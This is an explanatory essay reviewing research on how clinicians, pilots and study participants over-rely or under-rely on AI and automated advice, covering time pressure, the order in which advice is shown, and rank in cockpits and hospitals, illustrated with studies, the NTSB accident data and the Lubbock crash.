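In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant whose pumps they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. The operators tended to use the controller when they trusted it more than themselves, and to take over when they trusted themselves more. This suggests that a doctor may accept a wrong dose from an AI she considers mediocre if she trusts her own judgement even less. Experience should protect her by making her more confident, but PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes the evidence as conflicting. Clinicians who are surer of their own decisions rely less on technology, but long familiarity with a system can lead them to doubt their instincts.

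*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people who were unsure of their judgments responded to unreliable advice from a robot. Before the task, participants were reminded that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol over each image marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, received the robot's opinion, gave a second answer and confidence rating, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, but its opinions were random, so it disagreed with the participant half the time, whether or not the participant was right. Participants received no feedback on their performance.

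| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Missile decisions that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Change in confidence, answer kept after the robot agreed | +16 points | +16 points |
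| Change in confidence, answer kept although the robot disagreed | −9 points | −8 points |

In the second experiment, participants' initial answers were well above chance in accuracy, but their final answers fell below chance when the robot disagreed. The robot's physical form made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-size robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. In the second, participants reversed 65.1% of their answers in response to a plain machine that displayed its opinion as text, and 67.9% in response to a talking humanoid.

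The confidence ratings fit Lee and Moray's account. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66, compared with 49 for people who deferred to it. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. The higher a person rated the robot's ability relative to their own, the more often they deferred to it.

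Holbrook and colleagues remark that people might reasonably have dismissed a robot that disagreed with them half the time. But a participant could have drawn this conclusion only if she trusted her own answers. Suppose she knows that she is right 72% of the time. If her errors and the robot's are unrelated, a robot that is right 90% of the time should agree with her in about eight rounds out of 12, and a useless one in six. If she believes that she is right only 55% of the time, she should expect the good robot to agree in six or seven rounds, too close to six for her to tell the difference. Someone who underrates her own judgement therefore also loses one way to detect a useless robot.

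People who switched to the AI's answer remained unconvinced. Their confidence stayed at about 48 in the first experiment and rose from 50 to 54 in the second. These participants worked alone and could only choose an answer, whereas on a hospital ward they would still have a doubt that a colleague could draw out. People may be less likely to raise doubts later when the AI agrees with them, since agreement raised confidence by 16 points even though it contained no information.

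The experiments do not show how soldiers or doctors would behave. The participants came from a university sample and an online sample, the task did not resemble real target identification, and the stress was mild. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer. They could not look at the symbol again, whereas a doctor who doubts a dose can usually check it.

People's stated opinions of an AI are a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice. Gaube and colleagues gave eight chest X-ray cases to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Human experts wrote the advice for each case, and it was wrong in two. Some participants believed the advice came from an AI, and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but the supposed source made no significant difference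 to their diagnostic accuracy. Wrong advice misled both the radiologists and the other physicians, whichever source they believed it had. At least part of automation bias may therefore be a readiness to accept advice whether it comes from a person or a machine.

Individuals also differed greatly in how they responded to wrong advice. Given wrong advice in two cases, 28% of the radiologists got both cases wrong and 28% rejected the advice both times. For the other physicians, the figures were 42% and 17%. With only two such cases per person, luck could account for much of this variation, and nothing that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be misled.

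These physicians did feel less sure of their diagnoses when they were wrong, which could help a team catch errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), by contrast, clinicians' confidence did not vary with whether their decision-support tool was right. They diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They felt somewhat more confident with the tool than without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

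### Professionals with wrong advice

In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

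| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three experience groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, so a hospital that watched its staff work with a reliable AI would have trouble telling who could cope with its errors. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

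The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones but has no comparison with unaided reading, so some of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers may be help from the right suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones. The AI was simulated, no patient depended on the answers, and, as Sánchez points out, 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. The radiologists also worked individually, so the experiment doesn't show whether a colleague would have stepped in.

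Language models pose a slightly different problem, because they give their reasons in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the recommendations in three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, and for the first-choice diagnosis alone it was 18 points.

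The average gap of 14 points probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the three altered cases was about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also cannot show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it.

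No direct replication has followed, but a related trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, came out in June 2026. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again three of the six contained serious errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on assessments by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, which suggests that the physicians without these cues missed errors they could have caught. The trial gives no new estimate of the harm from wrong advice, because both groups received the same wrong advice.

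### Why the estimates differ so much

Older figures look much lower. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of automated decision support. They found that clinicians changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in about 6% to 11% of cases, and that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%.

Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. Suppose a doctor is right at first in 70 of 100 cases and the advice is wrong 30% of the time. She would then get wrong advice in 21 of the cases she had judged correctly. If she follows it in a third of those, she abandons a correct judgement in 7% of all cases, but in 33% of the cases where wrong advice could have misled her. Dratsch and colleagues counted only mammograms with wrong suggestions, so their figures were bound to look worse. The 26% is also a relative increase, which would raise an error rate of 20%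 to about 25%. Inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment gave about four times as many wrong ratings when the suggestion was wrong as when it was right, although a comparison with unaided readers might well have given a smaller ratio.

People can also make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its recommendation, because a case that misleads the AI may be hard for them too. If nobody in a study works unaided, researchers may blame the AI for errors that people would have made anyway.

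The task also matters, including how easily a person can see that the advice is wrong. The X-ray cases in which wrong advice did the most damage included two where the abnormality was in a part of the image that readers often overlook. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. Holbrook's participants were an extreme case because they could check nothing. Clinicians given a heart trace along with a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, according to *Black Box Warning*.

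However, people can still follow a wrong recommendation when they would easily spot the error unaided. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified samples by their mix of dark and light cells. On the samples where a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations, people working alone made errors 4% of the time. People with the AI made errors 32% of the time if they had received information about its errors beforehand and 35% if they had not. But on the samples that people working alone found hardest, the AI cut the error rate from 13% to between 3% and 5%.

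Whether people commit to an answer before they see the advice may also matter. Someone who has written down 10 micrograms will at least notice if the AI recommends something else. Most of the evidence on reliance comes from experiments that ask for an answer first. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered, saw the advice and answered again. Fast work often leaves no time for a first answer, so these studies may overstate how independent people would be on a ward. But a first answer does little to keep people from deferring to the AI when they have little confidence in that answer. Holbrook's participants all answered first, then reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed.

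### When errors are rare

In all these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good clinical system would be, which could bias the results in either direction. Frequent errors give people more chances to notice that something is wrong, which would make them more careful than they would be at work. They also give people more practice at catching errors.

Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for objects in images like those from a baggage scanner. They missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and about 30% when only one image in 100 did. These people had no AI, but a doctor who checks the doses an AI recommends for errors faces a similar task. After a week of correct doses, she expects the next one to be correct too and looks at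 it more briefly.

Her expectation is reasonable, and with an AI this accurate she is right to give little weight to a vague impression that a dose is wrong. But she should still check the patient's name and weight, and people tend to lose that habit too when errors are rare.

A more accurate AI can make patients safer even if it leaves people worse at catching its errors. Suppose a system is wrong in 30 cases out of 100 and the staff catch half of its errors, so 15 get through. If it is replaced by a system that is wrong in one case out of 100, and the staff stop expecting errors and catch only a fifth of them, fewer than one error per 100 cases gets through. But the hospital can no longer count on its staff to catch the errors that remain. If the new system gets worse, perhaps because a software update makes it misread body weights, many errors may get through before the staff start looking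 for them again.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also give an AI too little weight. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Copying the model's answers would have raised most physicians' scores far more than consulting it did.

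The trial did not measure why. The physicians may have under-relied on the model by dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked it poor questions and never seen its best answers. The sample was also small, so a benefit of up to 8 points can't be ruled out. Most studies do find a benefit from AI help. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, counted 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and 76 of them reported positive results. Few measured patient outcomes, though, and clinicians who improve with AI can still do much worse than the AI alone.

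People do not always prefer a machine's advice to a person's. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants received numerical predictions about teachers. In all three, participants were no more likely to follow a prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, and in the third, which tested civil servants, they were less likely to. This is a sign of scepticism, but it counts as under-reliance only where the algorithm was right.

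The mammography experiment provides clearer evidence that people reject good advice. Even when the AI's suggestion was correct, the most experienced radiologists gave a different, wrong rating 17.7% of the time. With a more accurate AI, these errors could easily become more common than errors after wrong suggestions. Suppose the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 mammograms and these radiologists respond to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment. They would misgrade about 27 of the 50 mammograms with wrong suggestions and about 168 of the 950 with right ones.

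The radiologists would probably trust a better AI more, which would reduce the second number but raise the share of wrong suggestions they accept. One kind of error may also be more serious than the other, since a rating one step too high may only mean another scan, while one that is too low may delay cancer treatment. But a hospital that responded to the 27 by telling its radiologists to be more suspicious of the AI in general could easily add to the 168. The radiologists would need to be more suspicious of the wrong suggestions in particular, which requires something to check suggestions against and the time to do it.

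## What time pressure does to the decision

Suppose the junior doctor can check the AI's dose against the patient's weight, which is on a chart at the foot of the bed. Reading the chart takes 15 seconds, and on a quiet afternoon she would do it. But now the patient's blood pressure is falling and the senior doctor's hand is on the pump. The time pressure changes her decision in three ways.

Time pressure makes checking the AI's recommendation more harmful, because the patient gets worse while the clinician checks. The delay term in the threshold formula represents this harm, and if it is large enough, the clinician is right to skip the check.

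She also takes in less when rushed. Suppose that with time to look properly she disputes 80% of wrong doses and 10% of right ones, as before, but that at a glance she disputes 50% of wrong ones and 20% of right ones. If the AI errs 5% of the time, then out of 1,000 doses she disputes 25 of the 50 wrong ones and 190 of the 950 right ones. Her doubts are now correct only 12% of the time, down from 30%. She ought to trust her hurried doubts less, but they may feel just as strong as her considered ones.

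Finally, her objection may come too late to change anything. If only a quarter of her objections reach the senior doctor before the drug starts, her chance of correcting a wrong dose falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and her chance of overturning a right one falls from 0.1 to 0.025. The threshold rises from 0.11 to 0.25, although her knowledge of the dose hasn't changed.

### Why haste can raise or lower reliance

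Most theories predict that people rely more on AI when they are in a hurry, because accepting a suggested dose takes far less attention than working one out. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, add anchoring as another reason. Adjusting away from a suggested number takes effort, and people under time pressure stop adjusting sooner. If the AI suggests 20 micrograms and the junior doctor would normally adjust down to 16, she may now stop at 18. Some extra reliance is also reasonable, since she should accept more advice unchecked when checking is harder to fit in and the AI is usually right.

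*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments that found opposite effects of time pressure. In *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), Rice and colleagues found that people depended more on an automated aid when time was short. Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that people relied less on an aid under time pressure.

In experiments related to Rice's, people searched for targets in a simulated drone task. With plenty of time, they tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and did as well as the aid or better. When the aid was unreliable, time pressure made the results worse. So a deadline can correct under-reliance as well as cause over-reliance, depending on how good the advice is. In Rieger and Manzey's study, participants screened X-ray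 images of luggage and had either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each. The shorter limit never improved their overall results, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

One likely reason for the conflict is that a deadline can leave people less time to examine the case or to consider the advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) discusses two experiments that fit this explanation. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of a task, and those with less time were less likely to move far enough away from a wrong prediction. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's recommendation only after people had given their own answer, and those with less time were less likely to switch to it. In both experiments, hurried people stayed closer to whatever came first. If that pattern holds, time pressure would cause over-reliance on the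 AI when its advice comes first and under-reliance when people form their own judgment first.

This is only a tendency. Cao and colleagues found it fairly consistently when they shortened the time for reconsidering, but shortening the time before the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance. The participants in both studies were also non-experts.

### Advice before or after a first judgment

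Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders directly. Their participants played doctors who used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half the conditions had a timer that allowed 60 seconds for each alien and turned red when the time ran out, though people could still answer after that.

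| | Score, no timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Choosing the best medicine scores one point, and choosing the second-best scores half a point. Over-reliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted.

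Without a timer, it made no clear difference whether people saw the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer. With a timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than those who answered first. They accepted more of the AI's bad advice but also more of its good advice, and scored about the same. The AI helped most under time pressure, because people without it did much worse when they had to hurry.

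The better order depends on how else the team could use the time. At these average speeds, someone who sees the advice first treats about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and scores about 22 points, while someone who answers first treats about 22 and scores about 17. Showing the advice first therefore looks better when there is a queue of patients. But if there is only one patient, who can wait an extra 14 seconds, asking for a first answer does little harm and gives the team a judgment that the AI has not influenced.

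People also differ in how the timing of advice affects them. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split participants into a group that over-relied on the advice more and a group that over-relied less. On hard puzzles with a timer, the group that over-relied more scored about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. The other group did about equally well either way and was faster with the advice first.

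In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people solved puzzles in alternating five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Once they had worked against the timer, they stayed fast without it, which may be why the timer did not significantly increase over-reliance. This suggests that the effects of time pressure can outlast the deadline, though practice could also have made people faster. A doctor who has learned to accept doses at a glance on busy nights may do the same on quiet ones. But the puzzles were a game with all the information on the screen, so doctors may behave differently.

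Briefly delaying the AI's advice might give people time to form a first impression without asking them for an answer. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had 17 people in virtual reality watch the ground from a simulated drone, with 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A coloured marker showed the AI's recommendation either immediately or after about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time with the immediate marker and 61.1% with the delayed one. When the AI was right, they were right 87.1% and 90.3% of the time, respectively.

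The delay alone may not explain the difference, because the instant AI was right 78% of the time and the delayed one 90%. One might expect people to follow the more reliable AI more readily, even when it was wrong, so the result suggests that the delay helped. But people had so little time to respond that some may have answered before the delayed cue appeared, and its error could not have misled them.

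Those figures come from people working alone. Baker and colleagues also report that simulated teams of eight were right 74% of the time after wrong instant cues and 100% of the time after wrong delayed ones. A computer combined individuals' recorded answers, weighting them by response time, so nobody heard a colleague's doubt or had to decide whether to voice one. If eight people are each right 61% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a simple majority vote, with ties broken at random, would be right only about 73% of the time. The perfect score is therefore probably due in large part to how the simulation combined the answers.

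### Pathologists against a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues tested pathologists on estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, a task from their own work. Pathologists make this estimate because some genetic tests need a minimum percentage to work. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may run a test on a sample with too little tumour DNA and wrongly conclude that a mutation is absent. Pathologists usually estimate from a brief look, since counting the cells takes too long.

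The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, first estimated the percentage in 20 image patches on their own. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same patches with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the patches had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real system, accurate on about half the patches and wrong by varying amounts on the rest.

The AI helped on average. Without the countdown, the experts' estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, they were off by 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI. Experts who used the AI under the countdown were therefore slightly more accurate than those who had neither.

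To count harmful advice, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 judgments made with the AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of this cut-off. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7% of all the judgments. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought estimates closer to the truth on average.

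The countdown did not make such reversals more common, since 19 of the 38 happened with it and 19 without. The errors in these cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. But this difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only 19 cases in each group and the errors varied widely.

The evidence that the countdown increased reliance is stronger. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

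reliance = distance moved from first estimate / (distance moved from first estimate + remaining distance to the AI's estimate)

An expert who first said 30%, saw the AI's 50% and answered 40% would score 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5, on reliance. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In a separate statistical model, the weight of the AI's estimate also rose, from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Experience mattered more than the countdown. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, so the model's predicted reliance is about 0.18 lower for people with over 15 years in the job than for those with under five.

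All these figures are weakened by the lack of a second round in which the experts assessed the patches without the AI. People who estimate a percentage by eye rarely give the same number twice. An expert might say 24% one day and 27% two weeks later, crossing the cut-off without any influence from the AI. If the new answer was wrong and the AI happened to make the same mistake, the experiment would count this as a correct answer overturned by wrong advice. The reliance formula also counts any change as reliance, even a move away from the AI's estimate. Since hurried estimates are probably less consistent, part of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 may be noise.

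The countdown was also a weak substitute for a real deadline. Pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, rather than from the risk that a patient will die in the ten seconds it takes to look at one. The study gives reasonable evidence that experts in a hurry move somewhat closer to an AI's answer, but it does not settle whether they make harmful reversals more often.

### Trauma decisions with a late recommendation

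Mastrianni and colleagues simulated an emergency more closely. They recruited 35 surgeons, doctors and other providers from six US health systems, all trained in trauma care, and asked them to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. The researchers chose 12 cases from real patients in which at least one of the two decisions was a close call. A voice described each case for about 90 seconds, as an ambulance crew and a bedside examiner would, and participants then had 30 more seconds to answer. A technical fault removed one participant's decisions, leaving 816.

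They had no AI in three of the cases. In another three, a display gathered the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also gave recommendations after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made nine of its 12 recommendations correct.

| | Correct, if the final answer came during the report | Correct, if it came after the report |
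|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Information only | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

Overall accuracy was about 56% without AI and between 64% and 68% with information and recommendations. After adjustment for differences such as specialty, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without AI, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.7. Accuracy with information alone was not clearly different from accuracy with recommendations or without AI. None of the displays changed how long people took.

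The recommendations may not explain the whole gain. Answers that people settled on during the report, before any recommendation appeared, were already more accurate in the cases with recommendations, even though the display until then was the same as in the information-only cases. Some people later corrected wrong early answers, which removed those answers from the first column, but there were too few corrections to explain the whole difference. Chance or differences between the cases may explain the rest.

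In about a third of the decisions that came with an AI recommendation, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. In most of the rest, they had already chosen an answer, so the recommendation worked like a late challenge from a colleague. Participants changed 15 of the 66 wrong answers that a correct recommendation contradicted, and two of the 31 right answers that a wrong recommendation contradicted.

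When a wrong recommendation appeared in time, participants gave the right answer in 36 of 71 decisions and a wrong one in 34, and in one they ran out of time. In 26 of the 34, they had already chosen the wrong answer before they saw the recommendation. At most eight of the errors could therefore have come from following it, though the agreement may have discouraged people from reconsidering the other 26. More errors came from the 51 cases in which people kept a wrong answer despite correct advice. Accepting every recommendation would have made them right 75% of the time.

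These results fit the idea that hurried people stay with whatever came first. They also show that asking people for a first judgment in an emergency protects them from wrong advice but makes them slow to accept right advice. An AI that gives its recommendation earlier would have more influence, but it would have fewer findings to work from and so would probably be wrong more often.

Although each participant worked alone, several worried that if they went against the AI, colleagues might distrust them or a court might hold it against them later. A surgical resident expected that junior doctors "may be more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. Another resident thought disagreeing would be hard but possible, since doctors already overrule test results that don't fit the patient. If the first resident is right, showing the recommendation to the whole room makes disagreeing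 with it personally riskier, even before anyone senior has spoken.

### Workload and long shifts

Yesil's *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (October 2026) reported that emergency doctors used an AI less the longer they had been at work, a change over the hours of a shift rather than the seconds of a countdown. The report covers a trial in *Nature Medicine*, *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, whose summary describes a safe introduction and a steady decline in use over four weeks.

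The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of one emergency department, and only one unit had the AI. According to Yesil, reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the AI fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Within a shift, the odds that a doctor would open the AI fell by 28% with each additional hour. At that rate, a doctor who opens it for half of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% of them after four hours and 7% after eight.

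Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue. Tired doctors may well have skipped an extra step, but the department may also have been busier later in a shift, or the remaining work may have needed the tool less. The fall over four weeks could partly be novelty wearing off. Doctors still used the AI for some work, and the odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, so there is no sign that the AI, as doctors used it, shortened stays.

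Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions with the help of an automated planner, and tightened the time limits towards the end. Participants then used the planner more often, but the researchers found no significant change in their approach to the problem. The planner did part of the work they had to finish anyway, whereas the emergency doctors could treat their patients without opening the AI. People under pressure may use a tool more when it saves them work and less when it adds a step.

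Neither result shows how often people accepted wrong advice. A doctor who doesn't open the tool can't be misled by it, and she relies on it too little only if it would have told her something correct that she didn't already know. In the invented case, the dose appears on the screen without anyone asking for it, and accepting it takes less effort than checking it. The same tiredness that kept the emergency doctors from opening their AI could therefore lead the junior doctor to accept the dose.

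## Risk, discomfort and rank in cockpits and hospitals

Suppose the junior doctor does read the chart and finds that the AI has used the wrong weight. She has strong evidence that the dose is wrong, but the senior doctor has approved it, so she has to contradict someone of higher rank within seconds. Most research on this step comes from cases in which a colleague, rather than an AI, made the mistake. Rank clearly matters in these cases, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of inexperience, workload and failure to notice the mistake.

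### Errors that nobody caught

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents in the United States. Its *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 cases between 1978 and 1990 (36 accidents and one incident) in which investigators had named the crew's actions as a cause or a contributing factor. The Board listed 302 errors and classed 70 of them as failures to monitor or challenge, in which one crew member did not catch another's mistake. Such failures occurred in 31 of the 37 cases. First officers, who rank below the captain, made 54 of the 70.

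Most of the uncaught mistakes were serious. The Board had already named 53 of them as causes of accidents and 12 more as contributing factors. In 19 cases, crew members failed to monitor or challenge after the last mistake that caused the accident, when they often had their final chance to prevent it.

| Kind of mistake | Number | Linked to a failure to monitor or challenge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
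| Awareness of the situation, such as descending too early | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decision, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Handling of the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedure, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| All others | 43 | 9 | 21% |

The shares are only a rough guide to how often crews let a mistake pass. In some cases the evidence did not show whether anyone had objected, and when one failure covered several similar mistakes, the analysts linked it to only one of them. Still, the difference between decisions and procedures is large. The NTSB suggests that a first officer can point out a skipped checklist item without much argument, but questioning a decision may look like questioning the captain's authority.

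Timing may matter as much as authority. Of the 28 uncaught decision errors, 20 were failures to act. Typically, the captain did not go around (abandon the landing and climb away). A wrong action happens at a definite moment, but a captain who has not yet gone around may still do so in the next few seconds, so the first officer can keep waiting for the captain to correct the mistake until it is too late to speak up.

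### What accidents alone cannot show

The NTSB found at least one failure to monitor or challenge in 84% of these accidents. Its analysts could not tell whether the crew member had noticed the mistake and kept quiet or had never noticed it. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter about the study, explains that errors of attention or reasoning rarely leave a trace in the wreckage. HuffPost reported that 84% of the accidents happened because first officers were reluctant to contradict senior pilots, which the NTSB did not find.

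Even if every one of these first officers had noticed the mistake, the figure would not show how often first officers keep quiet. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 flights, each captain makes one dangerous mistake. First officers challenge 900 of the mistakes, and captains correct all but 18 of those. Nobody challenges or corrects the other 100. If half of the 118 uncorrected mistakes lead to an accident, there will be 59 accidents, and in 50 of them, or 85%, nobody will have challenged the captain. That is close to the NTSB's figure, even though the first officers challenged 90% of the mistakes.

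If they had challenged only half of the mistakes, there would have been 255 accidents, more than four times as many, but the share in which nobody challenged the captain would have risen by only 13 points, to 98%. Speaking up could therefore prevent many accidents without changing this share much.

A sample of accidents also leaves out needless challenges. If a first officer talks a captain out of a good landing, the aircraft usually goes around and lands safely a few minutes later, so there is no accident to investigate.

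The NTSB's result is compatible with that of Noort and colleagues, who found voiced concerns in nearly every accident they examined. Noort and colleagues counted accidents with any voiced concern, while the NTSB counted particular mistakes that nobody caught. A crew can, for example, talk about the weather throughout the descent without anyone questioning the captain's decision to land.

The Board did compare some features of the accident flights with ordinary flying. Seven of the 16 crews for which it had information (44%) were on their first flight together, compared with an estimated 3% to 11% of flights at four airlines it surveyed later. Pilots who have just met may not know how their partner will take a correction, but they also have less practice working together. With information on only 16 crews, the true share could be well above or below 44%.

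### The first officer who asked

A later accident shows how rank can affect someone who has noticed a problem. On 27 January 2009, a cargo aircraft crashed short of the runway in freezing drizzle at Lubbock, Texas. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) attributes the crash partly to a steep authority gradient. The captain had 13,935 hours of flying experience, including 2,052 in that type of aircraft. The first officer had 2,109 hours, including 130 in that type. Colleagues called the captain a "guru", according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

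The first officer was flying the approach on autopilot when the flaps, the wing panels that let an aircraft fly slowly, failed to extend evenly. The airline had trained both pilots to go around if this happened. Instead, the captain tried to fix the flaps without telling her his plan, and neither of them properly monitored the airspeed. The aircraft repeatedly warned them that it was close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. She asked, "should I go around?" He said no, and then took the controls about 700 feet above the ground. An automated warning to pull up sounded, but he did not apply full power until 17 seconds later. The aircraft stalled just before it hit the ground. Both pilots survived, the captain with serious injuries.

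She did not need his permission, because the airline's handbook said the pilot flying should call "go around" and begin the climb. She told investigators that asking was her way of saying she wanted to go around "without stepping on toes". When he refused, she assumed he had a good reason. After he took over, she was still worried but said nothing more, and she could not explain why.

Rank seems to have affected her in two ways. Her wish not to offend him raised her challenge threshold, the level of doubt she needed before objecting, so she phrased an instruction as a question. His refusal then made her doubt him less, because she took it to mean that she was probably wrong.

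The second effect can be reasonable, since a pilot with 130 hours on an aircraft should usually give weight to the opinion of one with 2,052. But the stall warnings did not depend on either pilot's judgement, and she knew that company policy was to go around when they sounded. The warnings were the kind of specific evidence that should still count when an expert disagrees.

The Board also blamed her limited training in assertiveness and the captain's quick dismissal of her question. It listed fatigue as a contributing factor and thought it had probably impaired the captain. The accident is therefore good evidence that rank can silence a worried pilot, but it cannot show how much difference a less experienced captain would have made.

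Experiments with inexperienced pilots give some support to both effects. In *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* (Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues, 1998), participants expected the captain to be more skilled than another crew member, even though the two were described in identical terms. People who assume this discount their own judgement before they have any reason to. *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, by contrast, reports that participants deferred more to a captain who seemed to have more authority, while their ratings of his trustworthiness made no difference. They also took longer to decide to oppose him than to go along with him, a delay that could matter on a final approach. These participants had almost no real flying experience, so airline pilots may weigh skill and authority differently.

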